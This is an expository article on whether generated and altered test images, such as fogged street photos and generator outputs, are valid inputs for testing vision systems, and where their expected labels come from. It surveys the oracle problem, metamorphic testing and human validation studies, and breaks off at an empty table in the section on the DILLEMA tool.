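# Validity of generated test images and the ground-truth oracle problem

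## What is a generated test image, and where does its expected answer come from?

Computer vision systems extract information from camera images, such as the positions of cars and people in a street. Developers test them on images whose correct output they already know and count the mistakes. Real photographs of rare hazards are scarce, so testers often make their own images by altering photographs, rendering artificial scenes or sampling generative models. A mistake on such an image counts against the system only if the image is a legitimate input and the tester knows the correct output. Much of the research on both conditions concerns driving.

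In a clear-weather photograph of a city street, for example, someone has outlined a pedestrian on the far pavement and labelled the outline "person". A program then makes copies of the photograph, adding more fog to each one. The pedestrian turns pale, then becomes a grey smudge, and in the last copy only fog is visible at that spot. The last copy still has the label "person", so a detector that outputs no person there fails the test.

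Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog at five densities to Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs. Visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value, ranges from about 600 m in the thinnest fog to about 50 m in the thickest. The foggy pictures "automatically inherit" the labels of the clear ones, including the labels for people. The original photograph is the *seed image*, and a label that testers carry over from it unchanged is an *inherited label*.

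From 3,475 finely labelled photographs, the team kept 550 as seeds, choosing those with an overcast sky and a patch of real sky from which to take the colour of the fog. Both criteria concern whether the fog looks right, not whether the labelled objects are still visible. The team used most of the 550 pictures for training and tested on the rest. A network trained only in clear weather lost accuracy quickly as the fog thickened. Some of that loss surely reflects a weakness in the network, but some probably comes from pixels whose content nobody could have worked out from the foggy picture, and the scores don't separate the two.

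### Test cases and the three tasks

Wotawa, Klampfl and Jahaj (2021), in *A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems*, define a *test case* as a pair (I, x), where I is an image and x is the expected output. The test case passes if the system's output for I equals x. They had in mind a factory-style inspection system that grades the tiny drag-reducing grooves on aircraft skin. They divide image modifications into mild ones, which leave x unchanged, and severe ones, such as when a broken lamp leaves the picture black, for which the expected output becomes an error message.

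Somebody has to decide which group a change belongs to, and image similarity was a poor guide in a small trial on five photographs. Each altered picture was scored against its original with a standard similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Adding fog lowered one picture's score to 0.41, but an object detector still classified everything in it correctly. Another picture scored 0.93 after a change to individual pixels, but the detector no longer found the distant objects.

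The form of the expected answer depends on the task. In *classification*, it is one label for the whole image. The best-known benchmark, the 2012 ImageNet challenge, has 1,000 possible labels. In *object detection*, it is a list of boxes, each with a category, and the system adds a confidence score to every box it outputs. In *semantic segmentation*, it is a class for every pixel, and Cityscapes has 19 classes, including road, sky and person. Testers can require an exact match for classification, but they normally accept a close enough match for boxes and pixel maps. The task also determines how much of a test case is spoiled when an object is hidden. Fog over the only object in a classification image spoils the whole test case, whereas in a street scene it may spoil one box and leave the nearby cars testable.

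### Four ways to make the image

The most direct method is to change pixel values. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five *test input generators*, programs that produce new test images, usually from existing ones. Two of them do this. DeepXplore pastes in small patches of random pixels or lightens or darkens the whole picture, and DLFuzz adds noise. Both start from a seed image that the system classifies correctly and search for a small change that flips the output. The new image keeps the seed's label as its expected output, on the assumption that the change is too slight to affect what the picture shows. Riccio and Tonella consider such images more useful for security testing than for ordinary testing, because few cameras in the field produce anything like them unless they malfunction.

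Another method, still in heavy use, simulates a physical effect such as fog on a real photograph. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) adds fog at visibilities of 75, 50 and 30 m to photographs from the KITTI driving dataset, citing the difficulty of labelling real fog reliably. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) applies the idea to 270,000 training images from the Waymo driving dataset. The generated images again inherit their labels from the originals, and the physical effects are often much stronger than slight pixel noise.

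The alternative is to photograph real fog and have people label the pictures. Sakaridis and colleagues also did this for 101 pictures, labelling 33 finely and 68 only coarsely. They left the coarse ones out of the detection tests because a good detector might lose points for finding a difficult object that the annotators had skipped, while a worse detector that missed the object would not.

Rendering a 3D scene requires no annotators. The renderer needs the class and position of every object to draw it, so the labels are *known by construction*. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2019) produced 25,000 foggy street scenes this way. But these labels cover everything in the scene, including objects that fog may hide from the camera. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, therefore filters its annotations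 by visibility. Its audit compared the filtered annotations with the simulator's own pixel labels on 8,096 images, using thresholds fixed before any results were seen.

*FogDrive* also provides evidence on the question that the Cityscapes scores left open. In dense fog, a detector trained on clear scenes found about 25% of the labelled vehicles, while one trained on foggy scenes found about 59%, with a smaller share of false detections. This suggests that the images contained usable evidence of many vehicles the clear-weather detector missed, and that the labels for those vehicles were fair. It doesn't prove this, because a detector can learn to guess from the layout of the road. The remaining 41% could be detector errors or vehicles hidden by the fog.

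Generative models are the newest source of test images, and their labels are the least reliable. If a tester requests a picture of a pizza, the requested class can serve as the expected output. In *Supplementary material for testing deep image classifiers using generative machine learning*, Dunn built two test generators on generative networks, partly to get expected outputs along with the images. Other tools start from a seed image. Sinvad, one of the five tools that Riccio and Tonella compared, compresses the seed into a short list of numbers, slightly changes one number at random, and decodes the list back into a picture.

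Altering a seed image can change the class of object it shows. Sinvad generated images from house-number photographs showing a 5. People accepted 90% of the generated images as house numbers, but only 9% of the accepted ones still showed a 5. The accepted images are valid inputs, but the label inherited from the seed is wrong for 91% of them. A generative model can also add a cyclist that nobody requested, which makes the inherited list of objects incomplete. If there was neither a seed nor a requested class, there is no expected output until a person supplies one. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), human evaluators judge whether each generated image has kept its class, and they can answer "Unsure".

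### The oracle problem

In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever supplies the expected output or decides whether a test passes. The *oracle problem* is the lack of a reliable one. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, traced the term "test oracle" to 1978 and found 694 publications on the subject up to 2012. They point out that decades of progress in generating test inputs did little to help check how the software handles them. With no specification and no automatic check, the tester has to look at every output.

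They also define an ideal oracle, the *ground truth*, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can have "in all but the most trivial cases". A real oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. An inherited label can lose both properties. Suppose the right output for the fogged-over pedestrian is "cannot tell". The label "person" is then incomplete because it rejects that output, and unsound because it accepts a detector that guessed "person".

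A machine-learning system trained on labelled examples has expected answers for those examples, but Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, argue that the oracle problem "re-emerges" as soon as the system is given data from outside the dataset. They also doubt the dataset itself. They ran four well-known networks on the ImageNet challenge's 50,000 validation images, and for 2,269 of the images (4.5%), none of the networks had the official label among its five best guesses.

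Many of those will be ordinary mistakes, but the label list makes some of them more likely. It has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and an image of a castle may also show a stone wall, which has its own class. An image generated from such a seed has a doubtful label even before fog is added.

### Checking a relation instead of an answer

Without an oracle, a tester can still run a program on related inputs and check whether the outputs are consistent with each other. This is *metamorphic testing*, and the rule that connects the outputs is a *metamorphic relation*. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. The answer is hard to check on a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the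 tester can run the program in both directions and compare the distances. If they differ, the program has a fault.

For images, *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) uses object insertion. If a detector finds three cars in a street photograph, the tester pastes in a fourth and runs the detector again. The first three should still be detected. If one is missing, something is wrong, even though nobody labelled the photograph. *MultiTest* (2024) extends this to systems that combine a camera with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, and also requires the system to detect the inserted object. Its relation has to tolerate small differences because the detected boxes shift slightly between runs, and requiring exact equality would raise many false alarms.

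This check is weaker because it tests only whether the outputs are consistent. A detector that misses the same pedestrian in both the clear photograph and the foggy one passes. When the outputs differ, the relation alone is not enough to tell which of them is wrong.

The relation must also be true. Chen and colleagues note that theirs fails in a network with one-way links. Likewise, "the same objects in the foggy picture as in the clear one" fails once the fog is thick enough to hide something. Metamorphic testing removes the need for labels, but the tester must still judge that the change did not alter the right answer, just as with inherited labels. Newer tools still depend on this judgement. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make test pictures for a network that steers a car, with instructions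 to avoid anything "low quality, distorted, cartoonish, unrealistic". These instructions encourage realism, but a very realistic picture can still show a road that bends the other way.

### Where the hazards come from

Testers usually choose which hazards to depict from *CV-HAZOP*, a checklist by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues. HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) is an established method of risk analysis in which experts take each property of a system and ask what would happen if it deviated. Here the system is the path of the light, from its source through the air and off the objects into the camera and the algorithm. The team divided this path into seven locations with a total of 52 parameters, and combined every parameter with 17 guide words such as "no", "less", "part of" and "behind". For example, "less" applied to the transparency of the air most obviously means fog, while "as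 well as" applied to an object's reflectance gave them a surface with both dull and shiny parts, which causes glare. The 884 combinations took a year to work through and yielded 947 entries, since one combination can have several meanings. The list has since grown. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) starts from 1,470 entries and keeps the 954 that bear on safety and on the image itself. Each entry describes a deviation and the harm it may do to the system's output, so it is a good specification for a test image but doesn't give the expected output for that image.

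### What bad images do to a failure count

Invalid images are, roughly, those that people cannot confidently assign one of the task's labels. They can distort the number of failures, and *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021) found that they also inflate test coverage, a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised a network. The following example uses invented numbers to show the effect on failures.

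A generator produces 1,000 images from labelled seeds, and each image inherits its seed's label. The system's output differs from that label on 200 images, so the tester reports a failure rate of 20%. Reviewers then look at all 1,000 images.

| What the reviewers find | Counted as failure | Counted as pass |
|---|---|---|
| Image is invalid | 40 | 60 |
| Image is valid, inherited label still true | 100 | 720 |
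| Image is valid, inherited label no longer true | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

The 40 invalid images don't count as failures. Suppose that, of the 60 "failures" with an outdated label, the system gave the new correct answer on 45 and a wrong answer on the other 15. That leaves 100 + 15 = 115 real failures among the 200 reported. The other 85 came from invalid images or outdated labels.

The other column contains the opposite error. On 20 valid images, the picture had changed so that the inherited label was no longer correct, but the system still returned that label and passed. Counting these, the system failed on 135 of 900 valid images, or 15%. A tester who reviews only the reported failures to save time would count 115 and miss the other 20.

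## When does a generated image still count as a legitimate test input?

In the example of 1,000 generated images, the reviewers set 100 aside as invalid. That number depends on their definition of validity, and researchers use at least four. An image can count as valid if a person can confidently label it, if it resembles the network's training data, if it could occur in the conditions the developers had in mind, or if it is physically plausible.

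Three pictures show where these definitions differ. The system under test is a detector that should find every person. Two of the pictures are foggy copies of the street photograph. In *light fog*, the pedestrian is pale but easy to recognise. In *thick fog*, the pedestrian is completely invisible, though a parked car close to the camera can still be seen. The third, the *jumble*, comes from a generative model and consists of patches of asphalt, brick and car paint that don't form a street. The jumble is invented, but Riccio and Tonella found real examples among pizza pictures altered by Sinvad. Software accepted them, while people saw "an incoherent patch of disparate elements".

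| An image is valid if... | Light fog | Thick fog | Jumble |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person can confidently label it | valid | invalid for the pedestrian, valid for the car | invalid |
| it resembles the training data | depends on whether the training data include fog | depends on whether they include thick fog | may count as valid |
| it could occur in the intended conditions | valid if these include fog | valid if these include thick fog | invalid |
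| it is physically plausible | valid if the fog thickens with distance | valid if the fog thickens with distance | invalid, unless a camera fault could cause it |

### A person can confidently label it

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a human expert "can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". They compare a network with a square root function, which has the precondition that its input is not negative and should raise an exception if given −4. A network has no precondition except the size of the image, so a classifier of animal pictures returns the name of an animal even when given a photograph of a car.

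Dola describes the same difference in terms of specifications. A conventional program's specification assigns every possible input either a proper output or *e*, the error behaviour intended for invalid inputs. Most networks have no output like *e*, so testers have to decide for themselves which inputs are valid.

Recognition by people has a practical advantage over the other criteria, because the person who confirms that an image is valid also supplies its expected output. The drawback is that an image nobody can label from the list is never legitimate, whatever the reason.

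This definition of validity fits classification, where each image has one label. In a street scene, it makes sense only when applied to each object separately. For example, if people can confidently outline a parked car in thick fog but not a pedestrian, the image is still a valid test of whether the detector finds the car, but not of whether it finds the pedestrian.

### It resembles the training data

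Dola's own definition relies on the training data. Developers expect a trained network to satisfy, for some small error rate ε,

P(N(i) = S(i) | i ∈ V) ≥ 1 − ε

where N(i) is the network's output for image i, S(i) is the correct output, and V is the set of valid inputs, from which the training pictures are a sample. The condition covers only images in V, so a wrong answer on any other image doesn't violate it.

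Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, treats errors on images outside the training distribution as probably irrelevant to the system's task. He scored each generated image by how unusual it was and set the limit at the 99th percentile of the training images' scores, so about one training image in a hundred would also exceed it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, excluding images above the limit cut the errors found with one test method from 24,646 to 10,983. With another method, it removed only about 10%.

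Berend also retrained the network on the errors. Retraining on errors inside the limit gave better accuracy than retraining on unfiltered errors, and retraining only on errors outside the limit lowered accuracy by 55% on average. This suggests that the excluded images had little to do with the task. But he measured accuracy on a separate set of generated errors, and those results may not predict performance on photographs from the field.

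Whether the street pictures are valid depends on the training set. If it contains only clear weather, even light fog may fall outside the distribution, and testers who follow the definition would then discard a test they wanted. If the developers add foggy pictures to the training set, the same test image becomes valid. The jumble may count as valid in both cases, because its textures all resemble those in the training set.

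Whether a generated image should match the distribution of its seeds depends on the purpose of the test. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) distinguish *correctness*, or performance on new inputs from the training distribution, from *generalization*, or performance on a somewhat different distribution. They recommend checking that generated images match the seeds' distribution when testing correctness, but not when testing generalization, which requires a different distribution. If testers assume that an image keeps its seed's label, they recommend measuring how far the image has moved from the seed. They reviewed 30 papers on neural network testing from leading software-engineering venues and found none that checked the validity of the labels or the distribution of the generated images.

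### It could occur in the intended conditions

In automotive safety, an automated driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it should operate, and the European aviation regulator has adapted the term for machine learning. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, specified such a domain for a system that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible in clear daylight without fog or rain, and the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.

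They then checked the 12,212 synthetic pictures in an existing training set against this domain and found only 7,868 (64%) inside it. A picture can therefore belong to the training data and still lie outside the intended conditions. They could check only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the pictures came without weather data. When they later added fog to their test pictures, the recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the check could not detect that these pictures violated the written domain. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), being in the domain and being in the distribution are separate requirements, and a component should receive only inputs that meet both.

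If the developers intend a car to drive in thick fog, both foggy street pictures are valid, since such a car will eventually pass a pedestrian its camera cannot see. If they restrict it to clear weather, both are invalid. The jumble is invalid either way. Because validity depends on the written driving conditions, developers should settle these before the test. Otherwise they can dismiss an embarrassing failure by narrowing the conditions afterwards.

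Requiring the runway to be fully visible excludes hidden objects from the domain by definition. This requirement is harder to apply during a landing than a rule about position, because the runway has to be found before anyone can tell whether all of it is visible.

### It is physically plausible

An image is physically plausible if something in the world or the camera could have caused it. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts image degradations by cause, as this criterion requires, though it does not define validity. Its four sources of degradation are the environment, the sensor and its optics, image processing, and transfer faults.

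Similar-looking images can have different causes. Poor focus produces blur that varies with distance, movement while the shutter is open can also blur an image, and smoothing software often blurs the whole frame evenly. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector that handles artificial blur may still fail when the camera moves.

The same applies to fog. Real fog weakens the light from distant objects more than the light from near ones, so the far pedestrian disappears before the parked car. Common software libraries imitate fog with simpler operations, such as reducing brightness. If a filter makes the pedestrian and the car equally faint, the picture doesn't correspond to any ordinary fog. People may still recognise everything in it, which makes it valid by Riccio and Tonella's definition but physically implausible. No street looks like the jumble, but a faulty connection might scramble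 a camera frame just as badly, so a picture can be physically plausible even if nobody can identify anything in it.

Combined degradations are harder to judge. *TestifAI* (2026) presents a tool that estimates how well a network copes with several changes at once, such as noise together with low contrast. Domain experts choose the changes and their strengths. The paper uses the statistical distance between altered and unaltered images as a stand-in for validity. For one dataset, images at distances up to about 0.06 looked acceptable on inspection. But some images were identifiable while others at the same distance were not, and some at larger distances were easier to identify than others at smaller ones. The paper concludes that plausibility depends on the dataset, the changes and the application. The tool therefore keeps severe cases and reports a quality estimate with each, so that users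 can decide.

### Validity, realism and label preservation

*Realism* is how much an image looks like a real photograph, and some researchers treat it as part of validity. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, requires valid images to be both recognisable and natural-looking. Riccio and Tonella separate realism from validity, since a digitally altered dog may look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. A change is *label-preserving* if the seed's label is still correct for the changed image. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) assesses label preservation separately from validity.

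Each of the three properties can occur without the other two:

- **Validity.** DeepJanus, another of the tools in Riccio and Tonella's comparison, turned house-number photographs into black-and-white outlines. They look nothing like photographs, but people recognised many of them as house numbers, usually with a different digit from the seed's.
- **Realism.** Suppose a generative model turns a photograph of a dog into a perfect photograph of a car. The picture is realistic, but the label "dog" is false and the image is not a valid input for a classifier of animals.
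- **Label preservation.** DeepXplore lightened some pictures of handwritten digits until they were almost completely white. Nothing had turned the 5 into another digit, so the label was still true of what somebody had once written. But the picture no longer looked like the original scans, and nobody could read it.

The whitened digit shows that "the label is still true" can mean two things. It can mean that the label matches the scene the camera recorded, or that a viewer can confirm the label from the picture. For a clear photograph, the two normally coincide. In thick fog, the pedestrian is still on the pavement, but the picture shows no sign of them.

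Making a generated image more realistic can alter its content so that its label is no longer correct. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) added fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 clear-day driving photographs, using two libraries of fixed filters and four generative models. Three AI models that can interpret images judged the results. For one filter library, 97.5% of rejections were purely for an unrealistic appearance, while for two of the generative models, 74% and 67% were purely for altered content. The generative models had far fewer rejections overall, however. The judges also rejected about 7% of real photographs taken in rain and 8% of those taken in snow.

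### When the hazard hides the object

The power-grid pictures in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini et al., 2025) show the main difficulty with the human-recognition definition. SmartInside AI, a company that searches such pictures for anomalies, wanted to add Canadian snow to a photograph from South Korea. Ghobari and colleagues class two of the resulting pictures as invalid, one with nonsensical snowflakes and one with a white-out so dense that even experts could not spot an anomaly in it.

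The snowflakes are a generator's mistake, but a camera installed in Canada may well photograph a white-out. Ghobari and colleagues object to invalid inputs because they produce errors that would never occur within the system's intended operating boundaries. This objection is a good reason to discard the snowflakes, but it hardly applies to the white-out. Ruck and colleagues instead allowed their judges to accept the natural disappearance of distant objects in fog, so a convincing image of thick fog could pass their test even though the pedestrian is gone.

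One reply is that images in which people can't see the object are unfair tests. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* uses human performance as the baseline, which gives no reason to require a detection where people see nothing. Another argument for this reply doesn't depend on human eyesight. If fog is added to two photographs of the same street, one with a pedestrian and one without, until the pictures are identical, the first still inherits the label "person" and the second does not. A detector that always gives the same output for the same image must then fail one of the two tests, however it is trained.

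The other reply is that these images are fair tests with a different correct answer. Testers of conventional software deliberately use invalid inputs. For example, they give a square-root function −4 and expect an exception, so a result of 2 reveals a fault. Likewise, the expected output for the area where thick fog hides the pedestrian could be "cannot tell". The two identical street pictures then have the same expected output, which removes the contradiction. Each becomes a *negative test case*, an image on which the system should report that it cannot answer.

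The analogy is imperfect because −4 has no real square root, whereas a pedestrian either is or isn't standing on the pavement, even if the camera failed to record it. The square-root function can also check the sign of its input before it starts, while most detectors have no way to output "cannot tell". If a detector returns no box for the far pavement, the pavement may be empty or the fog may be too thick to see it.

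Whether a generated image is a legitimate input depends on what is being tested. An image of thick fog can't fairly test whether a detector finds the pedestrian, but it can test whether the system detects that the pavement is obscured. If testers delete such images, they lose the second test, and a system that confidently reports an empty street gets the same score as one that reports poor visibility.

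### Sorting the images

Testers can sort these cases into four groups by asking two questions. Does the image fit the system's task and intended conditions? If so, can people tell from the image what happened to the labelled object?

| Group | Street example | Use of the seed's label |
|---|---|---|
| Label still true | Light fog, with the pedestrian still recognisable | It can serve as the expected output |
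| Label changed to another class | A generative model has turned the pedestrian into a traffic sign | It is wrong, and the object needs a new label |
| In the domain but object hidden | Thick fog, in a system intended for such fog | It may be true of the scene, but it is unfair as the expected output |
| Outside the domain | The jumble | It has no use, and the picture does not test the task |

Light fog also falls outside the domain if the developers intended the system only for clear weather. The 100 invalid images in the earlier count of 1,000 could include both images with a hidden object and images from outside the domain, and these two kinds need different treatment.

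A street scene is inside or outside the domain as a whole, but each labelled object in it must be checked separately for recognizability. In thick fog, for example, a parked car can still be recognizable and keep its label while a pedestrian's label is no longer usable.

An image alone may not be enough to tell whether it is a legitimate test input. A uniformly grey frame can come from very dense fog or from a broken generator, and nobody can tell which by looking at it. Testers therefore need a record of how they made each image, including the seed and the strength of the change.

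## What do people see when they are shown generated test images?

If a valid image is one that people can confidently label, we can check validity by asking people what the image shows. Riccio and Tonella did this with images from the five generators they compared. Each generator started from images of the digit 5, either handwritten or cropped from photographs of house numbers, and searched for versions that a classifier no longer classified as a 5. Each contributed 100 handwritten digits and 100 house-number digits. Four of the generators also produced 20 images each from ImageNet's pizza class.

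The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Two people answered each of 110 surveys, 220 people in total, so two people saw each image. For the digits, they chose a numeral from 0 to 9 or an option saying that the image was not a handwritten digit or not a house number. For the pizzas, they chose pizza, "Another real-world object", "No real-world objects" or the class that the classifier had output. Every survey included one question with an obvious answer, and Riccio and Tonella accepted only workers who got it right. They counted an image as valid if both people picked a class and as invalid if both rejected it, and they excluded images on which the two disagreed.

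### House numbers that show the wrong digit

Among the handwritten digits on which the judges agreed, an average of 96% were valid. The house numbers were harder to judge because they are colour photographs only 32 pixels wide and sometimes include a neighbouring digit. The table below shows what happened to the 500 house-number images in the survey. Its last column is calculated from the published percentages.

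| Generator | Images shown | Judges agreed on validity | Valid | Valid and still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 100 | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 100 | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 76 | 46 | 4 |
| Total | 500 | 366 | 296 | 114 |

Of the 74 Sinvad images people agreed on, 67 (90%) were valid, and 6 of those 67 (9%) still showed a 5 and so kept their label. Across the five generators, an average of 38% of the valid images kept their label. The classifier's output differed from "5" on all 500 images, so a tester who trusted the inherited labels would report 500 failures, but people confirmed a readable 5 in only 114 of the images.

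The way the generators search explains much of this. The network that draws Sinvad's pictures was trained on house numbers of every kind, so it can draw a 1 as easily as a 5. If the search turns a 5 into a 1, a classifier that works properly will stop outputting "5", and the search counts that as a success. A good classifier makes few real mistakes, so the search is more likely to end on an image that has really changed. Consistent with this, an earlier study by the same two researchers found that images that caused errors were more likely to be invalid when the classifier was good than when it was poor.

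Feature Perturbations, which alters the output of a generative network's first layers, kept the label on 46% of its valid house-number images. Riccio and Tonella think it did better than Sinvad because it keeps the network's internal values within the range seen during training.

DLFuzz only adds slight noise, which should hardly ever turn a 5 into another digit, yet people read a 5 in just half of its valid house numbers. Most likely, many of the original photographs were already hard to read. The surveys contained only generated images and the one easy question, so they didn't measure how often people read a 5 in the original photographs. It is therefore unclear how much of the 62% label loss among valid house numbers comes from the generators rather than the original photographs.

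### Images between two classes

Kang, Feldt and Yoo, in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, did include untouched images. They tested whether Sinvad makes images that confuse both people and classifiers, using 100 seed images of handwritten digits and 100 of handwritten letters. From each seed, Sinvad and two methods that add noise to pixels each made an image that a classifier placed on the borderline between two classes. About 300 people per dataset then rated, from 1 to 5, how much each image resembled the seed's class and how much it resembled the rival class. Each borderline image received about 30 ratings.

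From the two ratings they calculated a confusion score:

confusion = 5 − |rating for rival class − rating for seed's class|

If someone rates a picture's resemblance to a 7 as 5 and its resemblance to a 9 as 1, the ratings differ by 4 and the score is 5 − 4 = 1, the lowest possible. If they rate both as 3, the score is 5. Random noise could also score 5 because it resembles neither digit, so Kang and colleagues added the two ratings as a second measure. Noise would get a sum of about 2, while a clear 7 and an image halfway between 7 and 9 would both get about 6.

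For digits, Sinvad's images had an average sum of 6.12, against 6.24 for the real ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. So people thought that Sinvad's images looked as much like digits as real handwriting did. But they were less sure which digit each image showed. Sinvad's version was the most confusing of the four in 55% of the comparisons for digits and 58% for letters, and people took longer over its digits, averaging 7.2 seconds against 6.1 for real ones. In some comparisons the real image was the most confusing because the handwriting was poor.

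Borderline images help testers find where a classifier switches from one answer to another, but an image that is half 7 and half 9 has no single right answer to use as the expected output. In the survey of house numbers, people torn between two digits had to name one of them or say that the image didn't show a digit. If one judge named 7 and the other 9, the image still counted as valid because both had assigned a class. Riccio and Tonella's definition requires that a person can label the image *confidently*, but their answer options did not measure confidence.

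*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* handles this better by including an "Unsure" option. The paper reports the share of images marked "Unsure" as an ambiguity score and treats a high score as a sign that the generator is producing nonsense. But "Unsure" covers both images that look like two things and images that look like nothing. In a foggy street scene, it would also cover an ordinary pavement where nobody can tell whether a person is standing.

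### Newer generators and larger changes

Riccio and Tonella's generators predate diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step and now make most synthetic pictures. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues compared a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, with two older types of network. These were a variational autoencoder, which Sinvad also uses, and a generative adversarial network, which learns by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from artificial ones. Each model produced 100 seeds for each of five tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet's teddy bears and pizzas. A search then altered the seeds that the classifier had labelled correctly until it mislabelled them. Two people judged each resulting image, and 364 people took part in all.

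The results depended heavily on the task. With the smaller of two step sizes, the diffusion model produced 71 pizza images that the classifier got wrong. People judged 70 of them valid, and 65 still showed a pizza. With the larger step, it produced 95 misclassified house numbers. People judged 22 of them valid, and only 4 still showed the seed's digit. From 100 seeds, no combination of model and step size gave more than 15 house numbers that were both valid and correctly labelled.

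One plausible reason is that no other class looks much like a pizza. A pizza with odd toppings is still a pizza, whereas a few strokes can turn a 5 into a 6. The answer list may also have helped. For ImageNet images, the options included "pizza" and eight classes that the classifier often output, and a blurry disc looks more like a pizza to someone who has just read the word.

Maryam and colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels. When the step was ten times larger, the share of valid images rose for teddy bears with all three models but fell from 39% to 23% for house numbers from the diffusion model. However, these were only the starting step sizes. The search doubles the step when a round brings no improvement and stops at the first misclassification, so a run that began with small steps may end up as far from its seed as one that began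 with large steps. The study also confined the compressed image to the range of values seen in training, which limits how strange a picture can get at either step size.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) varied the distance from typical images more directly. A setting called ψ controls how close the generator's input numbers stay to their average, with no restriction at ψ = 1.0. At that setting, two assessors accepted 11 of 25 images of handwritten digits (44%). At ψ = 0.6 they accepted 80%. Lower settings risk making the images too similar, which is a problem for a tester looking for unusual cases. The samples are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but as one would expect, people recognised images more easily when the generator stayed close to what was common in its training data.

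### Did the road stay the same?

Pictures of roads need a different kind of question, because a street scene doesn't have one label. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used three methods to alter images from a driving simulator to show other places, seasons and weather. *Instruction-editing* gives a diffusion model the picture and a command such as "change season to autumn". *Inpainting* keeps the pixels of the road and repaints everything else. The third method follows inpainting with a refinement step that reworks the whole picture so that the road and its new surroundings fit together.

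The systems under test steered a car to keep it in its lane, so the altered road had to have the same shape as the original. A program marked the road pixels in both images, scored the similarity of the two road shapes from 0 to 1, and discarded any altered image that scored below 0.9.

Baresi and colleagues then asked people whether the original and altered images in 108 pairs showed the same road, judging by its shape and the direction of the turn. They kept the answers of 35 people, 25 of them personal contacts and the rest from Mechanical Turk. At least two thirds of the respondents agreed on 87 pairs, and the researchers excluded the other 21.

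| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Program discarded the image | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports that the program wrongly accepted the generated image in 3% of the 87 pairs and wrongly discarded it in 18%. A tester may care more about the share of bad images that get through. The program accepted 3 of the 23 images in which people saw a different road, or 13%. It discarded 16 of the 64 in which people saw the same road, or 25%. Wrongly discarding an image wastes only computing time, because the generator can try again.

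These rates also depend on the sample, which the researchers balanced by picking 54 pairs that the program had accepted and 54 that it had discarded. In ordinary use, the program discarded about 48% of the images from instruction-editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and less than 1% from plain inpainting. The 3% rate of wrong acceptances therefore doesn't carry over to any one of the three methods.

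In a separate survey, people rated the realism of single images from 1 to 5, and they rated instruction-editing as less realistic than the other two methods. It also caused by far the most failures. In the conditions least like the training data, one lane-keeping system left its lane 66 times with instruction-editing, against 7 with inpainting and 4 with refinement. Some of those 66 failures may reflect real weaknesses in the system. But as Baresi and colleagues acknowledge, instruction-editing is also the method most likely to have caused failures through odd-looking pictures, since people find its images less realistic and the program rejects half of them.

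For lane-keeping, asking people about the road is reasonable. The researchers even left out snow and rain, since a slippery road may need different steering although it looks the same. They later applied the method to a system that drives through a simulated city, and extended the automatic check to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. The altered pictures led to 25 red-light violations and 3 collisions that had not occurred in the unaltered simulator. The survey covered only roads, so there is no evidence from people that the traffic lights in those pictures were still legible.

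### The missing pedestrian

In *DILLEMA*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people about several kinds of object in generated images. Their tool uses one model to describe a picture in words and a language model to change the description, for example from a foggy street to a snowy one. A diffusion model then draws the new scene, following the edges of the original. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each image, and a verdict needed at least four votes. Of the 100 altered street images in the driving part, all contained a road, 25 contained vehicles and 15 contained at least one pedestrian.

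| Question | Images | No agreement | Preserved, where judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
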